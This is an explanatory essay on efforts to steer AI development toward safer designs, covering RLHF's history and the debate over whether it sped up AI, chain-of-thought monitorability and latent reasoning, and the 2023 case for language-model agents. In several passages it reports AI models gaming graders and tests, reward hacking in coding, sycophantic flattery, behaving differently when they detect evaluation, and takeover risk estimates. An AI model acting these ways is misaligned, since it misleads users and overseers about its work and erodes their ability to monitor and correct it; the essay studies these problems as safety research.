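# How steering AI toward a safer paradigm could backfire

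## What paradigm steering is and what counts as a backfire

Paradigm steering is a deliberate effort to change which basic way of building artificial intelligence (AI) becomes dominant, for the sake of safety. People who attempt it mostly worry that advanced AI systems could escape human control. They expect some designs to be easier to align, meaning to make reliably do what their developers intend, and they want the field to settle on one of those. Some fund a research programme or publish a method, while others press companies to avoid an architecture they distrust. Steering backfires when the outcome is worse, by the steerer's own aims, than it would have been without the effort.

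### Paradigms in AI

A paradigm here includes a system's architecture, how developers train it and how it behaves in use. Many models can share one paradigm. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) traces three major paradigms through the field's history. In symbolic AI, programmers wrote out rules and facts and could follow every operation the program performed. Classical statistical learning required people to specify less of the intelligent behaviour in advance. Deep learning went further by letting large neural networks find useful representations themselves. These networks came to perform far better than the available theory could explain, so the field has already made one large trade of understanding for performance.

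Current arguments about steering are mostly about narrower choices within deep learning. The three that matter most here are whether developers train a system on human ratings, whether it reasons in words or in internal numbers, and whether it acts as an agent or only answers questions.

A language model is a neural network, a set of simple computing units joined by connections whose adjustable strengths are called weights. In pre-training, developers run enormous amounts of text through the network, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the network predicts the text wrongly. This stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts. Pre-training produces a base model with broad knowledge, which developers then refine in post-training. Much of that refinement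 is reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others to make the rewarded kind more likely. The reward can come from people's ratings, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), or from an automatic check that a sum is right or a piece of code works.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) associates each of these two sources of reward with a different paradigm. In the older one, people wrote or judged nearly all the data that shaped a model. In the newer one, reasoning models learn largely from whether their final answer is correct, which may give them no reason to keep their intermediate steps readable.

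When a model writes out those intermediate steps in words before it answers or acts, they are called its chain of thought. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of a riddle about something that is dark in the morning, lives up high until someone grinds it, and stays dry until it drowns. A model without written reasoning immediately answered "sugar cube" and gave a strained justification for every line. A reasoning model worked through the lines, considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, and chose the coffee bean.

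The words a model writes are part of how it reasons. Nearly all leading models use an architecture called the transformer, which passes numbers upward through a fixed stack of layers for each word it produces. Results from the upper layers can reach the lower ones only through the words already written, which the network reads back in. A long enough series of steps that depend on one another therefore has to pass through the text, which serves as working memory and which a person can read by default. Korbak and colleagues caution that the text may leave out part of the reasoning, and that a model could in principle give ordinary words its own meanings.

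The alternative is latent reasoning, in which the steps stay in the network's internal numbers. Its nickname, "neuralese", reached general readers through coverage of GPT-6 Astra, such as Semafor's *OpenAI’s new Astra model has private thoughts* (2026). OpenAI released the model in September 2026. Shortly before the release, Kahn (2026) reported in *Fortune* that OpenAI had built part of it with "recurrent depth", a technique that sends the internal numbers through the same layers several times before the next word appears. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) cites a "substantial decrease" from earlier models in Astra's monitorability, meaning how far an overseer can tell what a model is doing, and why, by reading its chain of thought. The change is one of degree, though. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* says that extra loops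 stop helping at some point, which limits the hidden reasoning, and that OpenAI probably set an even lower limit.

The last contrast is between models that only answer and language-model agents, which also act. An agent pursues a user's goal by calling a language model repeatedly. Each time, the model proposes a step, and surrounding software, known as scaffolding, carries it out with a tool such as a web browser or a file store. The result goes back into the model's input, and the loop repeats until the system finishes or fails. A model that only answers leaves it to a person to act on its output, for example by booking a flight it recommends, whereas an agent can book the flight itself.

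Developers can make these three choices separately. An agent can reason in words or in numbers, and developers can train either kind on human ratings or on checked results. Someone who steers the field on one choice may have no influence on the other two.

### From the order of inventions to the choice of paradigm

The idea behind steering dates to 2002, when the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed "differential technological development" in *Existential Risks*. This means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. Bostrom was pessimistic about bans because, in a world of many independent powers, somebody will probably develop any technology that is feasible and has large commercial potential. Imperfectly enforced rules may be good enough for ozone-destroying chemicals, but a single breach could end humanity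 if it released a self-replicating machine that could spread through the natural environment. People can still influence how fast technologies arrive, and perhaps in what order. Vaccines and sensors should come before biological weapons, and defences against hostile nanotechnology before the means of attack.

In an aside in the same passage, Bostrom comes close to describing paradigm steering proper. He considered the possibility that it matters how humanity reaches superintelligence, meaning intelligence far beyond the human level, and that "uploading" human minds into computers might be a better route than AI. That is a choice between two ways of getting a similar capability, made on the basis of safety.

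Telling a protective technology from a dangerous one is harder than the definition suggests. In *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, Michael Nielsen (2024) notes that Bostrom's paper recommended getting superintelligence early because it would help against nanotechnology. Nielsen suspects that few people today would call work on superintelligence protective, and he wonders how much such lists just reflect current worries. He also gives the example of a missile shield, which seems defensive but may make a country readier to strike first because it feels safe. Nielsen thinks Bostrom gave up on bans too quickly, since an imperfect ban can still be useful, just as house locks are worth having even though they won't stop a determined burglar. His main worry is that funders now use this category to decide what to fund, and could create more problems than they solve if they sort technologies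 wrongly.

Sandbrink et al. (2024), in *Risk-sensitive innovation*, divide the technologies worth advancing into defensive, safety and substitute technologies. A vaccine is defensive, a seat belt is a safety technology, and a solar panel that replaces a coal plant is a substitute. Paradigm steering belongs with the substitutes, because the favoured design is meant to do the job of the dangerous one. Sandbrink et al. say their overall approach requires people to foresee what a technology will do and to be able to change when it arrives. They conclude that both are sometimes possible, and use low-emission energy as their model.

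The AI Objectives Institute, a research organisation, now explicitly applies Bostrom's idea to the choice of AI design, presenting the exploration of "more alignable and governable" paradigms as part of its own strategy of differential technological development. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in an essay from the series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, describes three routes to more transparent AI. "Open agency" builds an understandable whole out of opaque parts, much as a corporation leaves a trail of memos although nobody can see inside its employees' heads. Interpretability research tries to make the networks themselves less opaque. The "new paradigm" route would replace machine learning, perhaps with something closer to traditional programming, where people understand a system because they wrote it.

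Carlsmith calls this last route by far the most speculative, and says that no new paradigm comes close to rivalling machine learning in power. He therefore suggests that developers could keep using machine learning up to roughly human-level systems, use those systems for alignment research, and switch to a new paradigm by the time anyone builds a superintelligence. Postponing the switch makes the proposal harder to dismiss, but it also means the proposal gives little guidance to anyone building AI now.

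Milder forms of steering stay inside deep learning. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes "interpretability by design", which means building networks whose structure makes them transparent. One example is the weight-sparse transformer, in which most connections are set to zero so that there are fewer paths to trace. Korbak and colleagues ask developers to weigh the loss of a readable chain of thought before adopting a new architecture. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes that companies regularly publish a few indicators of how readable the chain of thought is, so that they have more reason to keep it that way.

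### The case for steering

The argument for paradigm steering rests on a problem Carlsmith calls "generalization without room for mistakes". Developers want to know whether a powerful system would refuse a chance to seize control, but they can't offer it a real chance, because taking it would be catastrophic. They have to infer how it would behave in dangerous situations from how it behaves in safe ones, and a system might behave well in a test because it recognises that it is being tested. The inference is much less reliable when nobody can see how the system reaches its decisions.

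A paradigm that let people inspect how its models work would ease that problem for every model built within it. In an opaque paradigm, fixes may have to be redone for each new model and may fail without anyone noticing. Changing paradigms is also easier early on. Companies, tools and skills build up around the leading design, gradually causing lock-in, where switching becomes impractical. On this reasoning, a modest push at the start could achieve more than a lot of repair work later.

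The safer design also doesn't have to outcompete the alternatives. Carlsmith expects open agency to carry a competitiveness penalty, meaning extra cost or lost performance for the developer who uses it, but he thinks the penalty may sometimes be worth accepting. Even a slow and expensive system could help with the hardest safety research if people had good reason to trust it, and ordinary customers may want systems they can understand and correct.

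The argument assumes that paradigms differ a good deal in how hard they are to align, that someone can tell early which are easier, and that the same person or group can move the field. The difference between readable and hidden reasoning gives the first assumption some support. The second is much shakier, as Nielsen's examples suggest. Sceptics usually attack the third. They doubt that anyone has much influence over a technology with strong commercial pull, and suspect that when safer products have displaced harmful ones, it was mostly because they were also cheaper. If the sceptics are right, most steering will fail without backfiring.

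### What counts as a backfire

The baseline for judging a backfire is what would have happened without the steering, not the state of the world before the effort or the outcome the steerer hoped for.

If a foundation spends ten years on a transparent design that no company adopts, its steering has failed. But the danger is about the same as it would have been anyway, so the steering has not backfired unless the money would otherwise have paid for safety work that succeeded. If companies do adopt the design, and it lowers the risk a little but delays by a decade medicines that the foundation also cared about, the steering has backfired if the foundation, weighing its own aims, would wish it had not intervened.

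The most serious kind of backfire makes the original danger worse. Korbak and colleagues give a small example when they discuss showing a model's chain of thought to its users. Users could spot problems and report them. But companies, fearing lawsuits and bad publicity, might start training the chain of thought to look safe, and overseers could then no longer rely on it as a candid record of the model's reasoning. Korbak and colleagues don't recommend for or against showing it to users.

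Two people can agree on everything that happened and still disagree about whether steering backfired, because the answer depends on what companies would have built without it. Suppose a safety group persuades the leading companies to adopt a design with a 6 percent chance of causing a disaster. If the companies would otherwise have built one with a 10 percent chance, the group has cut the risk by four percentage points. If they were about to move, for commercial reasons, to a design with a 3 percent chance, the group has doubled the risk.

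The baseline also includes timing. If a rival was going to publish the same method six months later, the group brought it forward by six months and is responsible only for what those months changed. Nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise, so the evidence is indirect and often inconclusive. It includes how close other teams were to the same result, what companies had already planned, and how fast costs were falling before anyone intervened.

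Eight mechanisms can turn well-meant steering into a backfire:

1. Work that makes a paradigm safer can also make it more capable, and so bring dangerous systems sooner.
2. A paradigm that looks safe early on can inspire more confidence than the evidence supports, and people then neglect other precautions.
3. Steerers can act before they know which design is dangerous or after the field has settled on it, a bind that scholars of technology call the Collingridge dilemma.
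4. Where any one of several well-meaning actors can take a step alone, the most optimistic of them decides for the rest, which philosophers call the unilateralist's curse.
5. Developers of a safer but weaker design may strip out what made it safe in order to keep up with their rivals.
6. Research aimed at one technology can yield a different and more dangerous one that draws on the same knowledge.
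7. Investment and habit can build up around the favoured design until it persists even after its faults are plain.
8. A small group that chooses a technology for everyone, without any accepted right to do so, can provoke a reaction that damages its own cause.

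## Training AI on human ratings: did a safety method speed up AI?

Capability spillover is progress in general AI ability that results from work done for safety. The most debated example is RLHF, or training on human ratings. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind made the method practical in 2017, largely for safety reasons. In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, which relied on it, and a rush of investment in AI followed. Whether RLHF backfired depends on how much of that rush it caused, and on what companies would have done without RLHF.

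### How RLHF works

Ordinary reinforcement learning needs a reward function, a formula that scores whatever the system does. For a video game, a programmer can use the game's points as the reward. Nobody knows how to write such a formula for cleaning a table or giving honest advice. A person could score every attempt instead, but these systems may need thousands of hours of practice, and paying someone to watch all of it would cost too much.

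Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, got round this by training a second network, the reward model, to predict the person's judgments. Their learners were simulated robots and players of Atari video games. People watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one. These choices trained the reward model to score any piece of behaviour. The learner then practised by ordinary reinforcement learning, using the reward model's scores instead of a formula. Meanwhile people went on comparing new clips, so the reward model kept up as the behaviour changed.

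The reward model treats each choice as a noisy sign of quality. If it gives clip A a score of a and clip B a score of b, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is

exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b))

Two options with equal scores each have a 50 percent chance of being chosen. An option that leads by one point has a 73 percent chance, and one that leads by two points has an 88 percent chance. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions fit the choices people made. Similarly, the gap between two chess players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other.

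Training a language model this way usually starts with an extra step, called supervised fine-tuning. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors to write good answers to a set of prompts, and trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to imitate those answers. The contractors then ranked four to nine of the model's answers to the same prompt, which gave the reward model 6 to 36 pairs per prompt to learn from. Finally, reinforcement learning pushed the model toward answers that the reward model predicted would score highly. A penalty for straying too far from the supervised version made it harder for the model to exploit mistakes in the reward model. OpenAI called the result InstructGPT.

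### Why safety researchers promoted it

Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI, thought the simplest plausible way to align AI was to have people rate a system's actions by how much they expected to like the consequences, and to train the system to take actions they rated highly. He expected simple versions of this to have problems, because consequences can be hard to judge and a system might behave well until it could turn on its overseers. He hoped to fix these problems with more elaborate methods, in which AI systems help people judge actions.

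Before 2017, though, most machine-learning researchers he spoke to, and many alignment researchers, thought that learning from expensive human judgments was impractical. They saw little point in discussing how it might fail in the distant future. RLHF was meant to overcome that objection so that work on the harder problems could start.

The 2017 experiment largely succeeded. With 700 comparisons, the method nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on eight simulated robotics tasks, even though the ordinary version had access to the true score. Results on seven Atari games were more mixed, and with real human feedback the learner never got past the first level of Q*bert. In the most striking demonstration, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips, a behaviour nobody had a formula for, from 900 comparisons made in under an hour. Christiano and colleagues estimated that an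 Atari training run cost about $25 in computing and $36 in labour at the US minimum wage, so human judgment was now about as cheap as the computing.

InstructGPT then showed that the method could improve a commercial product. Raters preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When the two models were the same size, raters preferred InstructGPT 85 percent of the time. On tasks where the answer should have used only the text supplied, InstructGPT made things up in 21 percent of cases, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3. It also produced about a quarter fewer toxic responses when the prompt asked it to be respectful, though it was no less biased.

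Training the largest InstructGPT model took less than 2 percent of the computing used to train GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' tasks, spending more on alignment was more cost-effective than training larger models. That comes close to describing capability spillover, since a safety method had become a cost-effective way to make a product more useful. Christiano thinks RLHF did little to improve the abilities that make AI dangerous, and that it sped up progress mainly by making models more useful, which attracted money.

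### The dispute over ChatGPT

In early 2023 Christiano published a defence of his work on RLHF, and Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, challenged it. Habryka guessed that ChatGPT alone had advanced AI capabilities as much as about $10 billion of extra research investment, by raising OpenAI's value and starting an arms race between Google and Microsoft. He credited RLHF with most of this effect because he saw no other substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. When UBS analysts estimated that ChatGPT had reached 100 million monthly users within two months, he raised his estimate of its impact by half.

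Christiano replied that supervised training on good dialogues would have had a very similar effect. He thought ChatGPT took off because OpenAI had built it for conversation and made it easy to try, at a time when the public hadn't noticed how good language models had become. He "wildly" guessed that his own work on RLHF and early language models between 2017 and 2020 had sped up AI by a few tenths of a percent over that period, bringing powerful AI forward by a few days (0.3 percent of four years is a little over four days).

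Both estimates could be roughly right, because they are of different things. Habryka was judging a product that came out almost two years after Christiano left OpenAI, while Christiano was judging one researcher's contribution.

#### Did ChatGPT need RLHF?

Ouyang and colleagues ran the most direct comparison. Their raters ranked the RLHF model first, followed by the supervised model, GPT-3 with a carefully chosen prompt, and plain GPT-3. At the largest size, raters chose the RLHF model over the supervised one about 73 percent of the time. That is a clear advantage, but the RLHF model had also learned from tens of thousands of extra prompts, and the test measured how well each model pleased raters, which is what RLHF trains for.

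A second comparison is between two later OpenAI models. One version of GPT-3.5 learned by imitation, partly from model outputs that raters had scored highly, and its successor used RLHF. Christiano had seen side-by-side tests that suggested the successor was a real but modest improvement, but the two versions may also have differed in other ways, including their pre-training data.

John Schulman, who led the creation of ChatGPT, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that one round of training on human-written answers would not have been enough to build it. He said that several rounds, with people editing the model's own outputs each time, could have come "pretty close", but that this would have taken real work and looked a bit more like reinforcement learning. He also thought the chat format helped, because raters had struggled with the vague task of completing a text helpfully but had an intuitive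 sense of how a helpful robot should behave. His colleague Liam Fedus recalled in *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* that the team had not wanted to oversell ChatGPT "as a big fundamental advance".

Habryka's best counterexample was Microsoft's Bing chatbot, nicknamed Sydney, which became notorious in February 2023 for its aggressive answers. Another writer had guessed that Microsoft trained Sydney without RLHF, and Habryka argued from this that the next-best method, supervised training, produced a chatbot no company could sell. Others replied that Microsoft seemed to have done the supervised training badly, because Sydney repeated itself in ways that earlier supervised models did not.

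A fair test would start from one base model and give two teams the same budget for human labour. One team would use RLHF and the other several rounds of supervised training, and the public would use both versions through the same chat interface. Researchers would have to measure how often hostile users could get an embarrassing answer, as well as which answers people liked, because rare bad answers can stop a company from releasing a product. If the supervised version did as well, Christiano would be right that supervised training could have replaced RLHF. Until someone runs such a test, Schulman's account seems the best guide, and it suggests that RLHF made ChatGPT better and easier to build but was not indispensable.

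#### Did ChatGPT add $10 billion?

Christiano at first called the $10 billion figure unreasonable. He thought that if every influence on AI investment, from better chips to Google's decisions, got that much credit, the total would far exceed the real variation. He later pointed out that his objection was flawed because independent influences partly cancel out. A hundred of them, each moving investment up or down by $10 billion, would typically produce a swing of about $100 billion rather than $1 trillion.

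Habryka was counting nearly all spending on AI in 2023, which he put at $200 billion to $500 billion. On that count, ChatGPT's share was 2 to 5 percent, which Christiano accepted. They still disagreed about how much ChatGPT had sped up AI. Christiano guessed that without its release, powerful AI would have arrived one to four weeks later. Habryka guessed eight to sixteen weeks, partly because he thought the new money went more directly into building general AI than most AI spending did. He gave RLHF at least half the credit for ChatGPT's impact, so by his figures RLHF would account for at least four to eight weeks.

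The timing suggests that RLHF sped up AI only a little. Schulman told Patel that GPT-4 had finished training in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT came out. Christiano argued that the public would have noticed how good the models were by the time GPT-4 was released, if not before. But GPT-4 doesn't show what would have happened without RLHF, because OpenAI used RLHF to refine it too. The best evidence on investment would be what Google and Microsoft had planned to spend before November 2022.

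#### Was it only a few days?

In estimating that his own effect was small, Christiano assumed that somebody else would soon have developed RLHF. Habryka doubted this because, apart from Anthropic, many of whose staff had come from OpenAI, he knew of no other company focused on capabilities that had set up its own RLHF training before ChatGPT. Christiano answered that Schulman, a specialist in reinforcement learning who wanted to make useful things, would have built RLHF or something equally good. Habryka objected that Schulman was partly motivated by safety too, so his example is weak evidence of what people without that motive would have done.

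If a team with no ties to safety research had developed RLHF independently, that would be good evidence for Christiano's view. Without such an example, "a few days" is an informed guess by someone with a stake in the answer. Christiano also thinks his critics are focusing on the wrong work, since he finds it more plausible that safety-minded researchers did harm by helping to train language models than by developing RLHF.

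### Overhang and the price of a day

Christiano also has a defence, the overhang argument, that would hold even if RLHF did speed up AI. Holding progress back can lead to a faster jump later, because the easy improvements stay available and companies make them once enough money is at stake. If language models had stayed awkward to use after 2022, companies could still have made them larger while the public kept underestimating them. When somebody then made them easy to use, a much more capable system would have reached the public all at once, leaving less time to react.

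He makes the same argument about spending. He would rather see the first AI able to transform society cost $10 billion to train than $1 billion, because a field that already spends heavily can't suddenly multiply its budget. He even thinks the world would be safer if someone had somehow trained GPT-4 in 2012 for $250 million, using a larger number of worse computers, because further progress would then have been slow, expensive and easier to regulate.

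An objection to the overhang argument is that stored-up progress does harm only if somebody uses it. One reader asked whether it would be better to avoid RLHF and then agree not to rush ahead. The argument assumes that no such agreement would hold and that the world would not use the delay to prepare well enough for the jump.

Later in 2023 Christiano put rough numbers on this trade-off, in a post about language-model agents, which he considers an unusually safe way to build AI. Suppose some piece of work brings AI progress forward by one day now. Part of that progress would have come later anyway, so later progress slows down and returns r days. If a later day is worth v times as much for reducing risk as a day now, the net effect, measured in today's days, is

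rv − 1

Christiano guessed that r was about 0.5, with anything from 0 to 0.9 reasonable, and that v was probably about 2. The speed-up breaks even when r equals 1/v, so his central guesses imply no net harm or benefit. With v at 2, the world loses a full day if r is 0 and gains the equivalent of 0.8 of a day if r is 0.9.

Christiano's value of 0.5 for r needs a special argument because, as he notes, r must average zero across all kinds of progress. Speeding everything up by a day just brings the final result a day closer. Choosing 0.5 therefore means claiming that the field is neglected and full of easy gains that researchers would have found later, once more money came in. RLHF in 2017 fits that description fairly well.

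The boom after ChatGPT fits it less well. If early success draws in rivals who speed up progress further, r is negative. With r at −0.5 and v at 2, each day of speed-up loses the equivalent of two days. Christiano thinks the previous ten years of AI suggest the opposite, though he admits the matter isn't straightforward.

The case for a high v is that people do better safety work when they can study dangerous behaviour in real systems, and that governments respond to what AI can already do. Christiano thought one day of policy work in 2023 was worth far more than two days a few years earlier, and he expected the value to double several more times. At v = 4, an r of 0.25 would be enough to break even.

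But later days are worth more only if people are free to use them well. Habryka feared that ChatGPT had drawn Microsoft and Google into the race, which he considered less careful than the existing AI labs, and had made regulation harder. If a day in the middle of a race is worth no more than a day in 2018, then v is 1, and a speed-up makes up for the days it loses only if r reaches 1. The returned days must also come before the danger does.

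By November 2026 Christiano had joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation and thought the danger was close. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as saying that AI labs should stop their work on algorithms "right now". In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), he argued for a pause in algorithmic progress until the labs can protect their models and research secrets from theft.

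The same formula can reconcile this position with the overhang argument, which warns against pauses. A one-day pause gains a day now and loses r days later, so its net effect is 1 − rv. If the dangerous period has already begun, later days are no longer worth much more than present ones, so v is close to 1. With v at 1 and r at 0.5, each day of pause gains half a day. It is therefore consistent to think that speeding up AI did little harm in 2018 but would do a great deal in 2026.

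### Does RLHF hide problems?

Critics also charge that RLHF hides faults without fixing them. It rewards answers that look good to raters, so it may remove only the faults they notice. Developers could then trust their models more than they should. Some of the method's developers share part of this worry. Jan Leike, a co-author of the 2017 paper who later led alignment work at OpenAI, told 80,000 Hours that "we fundamentally don't think that RLHF will scale", because it assumes people can tell which of two answers is better.

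Training on human ratings produced small failures from the start. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues found that if people stopped giving feedback early in training, a system playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so it repeated the same rally endlessly. InstructGPT hedged too much. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that the result couldn't be predicted accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspected this was partly because they had told raters to reward humility.

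A much larger example came in 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and told them what they wanted to hear. According to Semafor's *ChatGPT's latest model 'noticeably more sycophantic'* (2025), the problem seemed to come from using users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as feedback. OpenAI's explanation, which the programmer Simon Willison (2025) quotes, describes reinforcement learning on reward signals from several sources, so human ratings were only part of the training. The episode shows that training on approval can create a fault, but this fault was easy to see, and the charge that such training hides problems is mainly about faults that nobody sees.

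In his Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, Christiano said that AI systems can notice when someone is testing them and already adjust to what they think the evaluator wants (Gibbs, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, 2026). He also warned that training rewards models for getting high scores rather than for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading (Field, *'Sock puppets'*, 2026). He told Patel that better graders would help for the next few generations of models, but that no single current approach had better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control.

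This is a serious warning from the researcher most closely associated with RLHF, but it doesn't apply only to RLHF, because a model can also learn to game the automatic checks that developers use to train reasoning models. To show that RLHF made things worse, critics would need to show that developers would otherwise have used a method that was harder to game, or would have searched more thoroughly for hidden faults.

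Christiano argued in 2023 that companies would not have made deep repairs without RLHF. They had plenty of other quick fixes for a badly behaved model, and he thought it far too optimistic to expect minor faults to force them to do more. Researchers could still study models trained without RLHF. They could also use RLHF to create realistic examples of a model fooling its overseers, by having weak raters train the model and stronger ones check the results. That answers the claim that RLHF makes hidden faults impossible to study, but it doesn't show that companies will look for them once a product seems well behaved.

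### Was faster adoption itself a safety gain?

Some people count the spread of RLHF as a success for steering. One participant in the online debate recalled that a decade earlier, alignment researchers had despaired of ever writing human values into a reward function, whereas now everyone assumed that large developers would use something like RLHF by default. If RLHF is safer than what developers would have used instead, the researchers who sped up its adoption did good. Its small competitiveness penalty helped it spread. InstructGPT at first did worse than GPT-3 on some standard tests, but Ouyang and colleagues removed most of the gap by mixing some of the original pre-training into the new training.

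How much RLHF helped safety depends on the alternative. It is a large improvement over hand-written reward functions, because people can recognise good behaviour that they could never specify. It is a much smaller improvement over supervised training on good dialogues, and some critics think this kind of imitation is safer because it doesn't push a model toward whatever scores best. Christiano doubts that imitation is safer when the two models are equally useful, though he calls the question complicated.

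His main defence therefore also weakens the case for RLHF, because the closer the substitute was, the less RLHF either sped up AI or made it safer. Another critic went further and argued that if companies would have developed RLHF anyway, the safety researchers achieved nothing by developing it first. Christiano answered that the timing mattered because developing RLHF sooner meant starting sooner on the harder methods that build on it.

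That early start helped less than Christiano had hoped. He had expected methods such as debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides before a human judge, to start giving interesting results with a mid-sized version of GPT-3, but he was off by a factor of about 100. He thinks the strongest argument against his work is that safety researchers could have waited for others to develop RLHF and spent those years on approaches that worked with smaller models.

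## Language-model agents: early safety evidence and what followed

In 2023, several people who worried about AI risk came to see language-model agents as a safer route to powerful AI than the alternatives. The agents of that year wrote their goals and plans in English that anyone could read. This was good evidence about the safety of those agents, but much weaker evidence about the agents companies would build three years later. Treating it as proof that later agents would be safe leads to more confidence than the evidence supports.

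### The 2023 case for agents

Christiano made his case in the post where he compared a day of progress now with a day later. He thought the danger of AI takeover came mainly from training a single opaque network ever harder to produce some result. But in an agent made of many language-model calls, each call does a small job that a person can understand and passes on its result in words. The agent pursues its goal through steps that a person would rate highly, and even the models of 2023 would avoid a sub-plan that people found unacceptable. Nobody has to reduce the goal to a number that the agent could exploit. Scaffolding also adds ability, so developers could reach a given level of usefulness with weaker models, which he thought were less likely to deceive the people training them.

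Based on this, it seemed to him that agents could become as useful as people before anyone saw serious reward hacking, which means scoring well by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task.

The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini went further in an essay for a contest on AI risk. Their main example was Smallville, a simulated town whose residents were language-model agents. Each resident had a file of observations, goals and plans in plain English, and a program fed the relevant lines to a language model to determine what the resident did next. One resident, Sam Moore, began a day with the goal of running in a local election, and by evening the whole town was discussing his chances. Anyone could read in his file why he was canvassing his neighbours.

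They argued that this design eases three alignment problems. The first is choosing the wrong reward. Researchers who wanted a robot to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside, and it learned to flip the brick over. A language agent can take the instruction in English, and its model already distinguishes flipping from stacking. The second problem is learning the wrong goal from a good reward. In one experiment, a system rewarded for opening chests learned to collect keys even when it had more keys than chests. A language model can infer that the spare keys are useless. The third problem is that nobody can see why a neural network acts as it does. A language agent's model is just as opaque, but the agent's goals and plans are stored in a file that people can read.

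Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also put numbers on the benefit. They started from an estimate by Carlsmith, who had multiplied four probabilities to get the chance that people lose control of human-level AI with catastrophic results:

0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95 ≈ 0.10

In order, these are the chances that safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones, that some system meets a situation that leads it to seek power, that its power-seeking grows until humanity permanently loses control, and that this counts as a catastrophe. The two philosophers divided the first and third numbers by ten and halved the second:

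0.04 × 0.325 × 0.04 × 0.95 ≈ 0.0005

The resulting risk is 0.05 percent, 200 times lower than Carlsmith's. Gentler reductions give 1.9 percent. Both estimates are fragile because all three reductions depend heavily on the same assumption, that an agent's goals and plans are what its text describes. If the text is a poor guide to them, all three reductions shrink together and the estimated risk rises.

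Neither essay called for a rush to build agents. Christiano said he would "strongly discourage" anyone from speeding them up for safety's sake, since commercial developers would make the same improvements anyway and the effort would achieve little. He mainly wanted evaluators to publish what agents could and couldn't do, and guessed that the benefits of sharing this were five to ten times the harm from any speed-up. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini thought it might be safest to build no agents at all. But they wanted any money spent on AI capabilities to go to language agents rather than agents trained by reinforcement learning, which is a clear proposal for paradigm steering.

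### The objection about training

Habryka accepted that a system made of small, readable steps would be safer, but he didn't expect companies to build one. He thought the fastest way to get a capable agent was to train it end to end, by having the whole system attempt long tasks and rewarding it for the result without specifying the steps in between. He expected the resulting system to be hard to audit, and called this approach among the worst ways AI could develop for anyone hoping to align it.

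Habryka also doubted that splitting tasks into readable steps helped much even then. He said AutoGPT, one of the best-known agents of 2023, did not really work, and he knew of no fair test in which splitting a task among sub-processes beat a well-written prompt. Another reader offered Voyager, an agent that played Minecraft, as a counterexample. Its developers had removed parts of the scaffolding one at a time and found that the parts mattered. Habryka conceded this was a good example, though he suspected a company with OpenAI's resources would get further with reinforcement learning and a little scaffolding.

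Christiano and Habryka made forecasts specific enough to check. Christiano expected a widening gap between what models could do with and without written reasoning and tools. He expected end-to-end training to add little, probably less than RLHF had, and thought models trained that way would still reason in steps that at least looked human. Habryka expected end-to-end training to make a big difference. He also predicted that chains of thought would become a less faithful record as models improved, and that reasoning inside the network would take over.

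Another objection was that the language model inside an agent might have goals of its own. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini replied that such a model answers one prompt at a time, doesn't know that its answers drive an agent, and could keep a long-term plan only in a memory file that people can read. One reader answered that a very capable agent must learn from its own experience, which has to go into the model's weights or its prompts. Either would show the model that it was part of an agent. The model also wouldn't need to store a plan if it could work out the same one each time. The reader granted that the defence was stronger if developers never trained the model as an agent, but thought they were unlikely to refrain because it would cost too much.

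### What developers built

Habryka was right about end-to-end training, which Christiano had wrongly expected to add little. *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) dates the first results that gave OpenAI confidence in large-scale training of reasoning models to mid-2023, around the time of this argument. The results made Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, confront the prospect that machines would become "meaningfully smarter than ourselves". Three years later, these models operate computers and carry out research projects.

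Language-model agents can learn reward hacking even though a user's instruction in English may give them no score to exploit, because developers now train the underlying model on scores beforehand. A coding model, for example, can learn to pass its tests without writing a working program. By 2025 the problem was familiar enough for OpenAI to include it in its standard evaluations. Agents still fell well short of people at most long jobs then, whereas Christiano had expected them to reach human-level usefulness before reward hacking became a problem. The problem may now be shrinking. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

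Christiano's prediction about the form the reasoning would take was more accurate. Models trained on results still write out their steps in ordinary language, and they depend on those steps for hard problems. METR, the evaluation group whose earlier work Christiano had been defending, found that the length of software tasks agents could complete doubled about every 182 days. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (Ward, Gould and Woodruff) gives a doubling time of 373 days for models without written reasoning. The comparison is rough because the two sets of tasks differ. But Ward and colleagues attribute most of the progress since GPT-4 to written reasoning, so the gap between models with and without it did widen, as Christiano predicted.

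Agents therefore still produced readable text, but there was one less reason to trust it. As Christiano pictured them, agents would take each step because a person would approve of it. Training on results doesn't ensure this, so somebody has to check whether the text is an accurate record.

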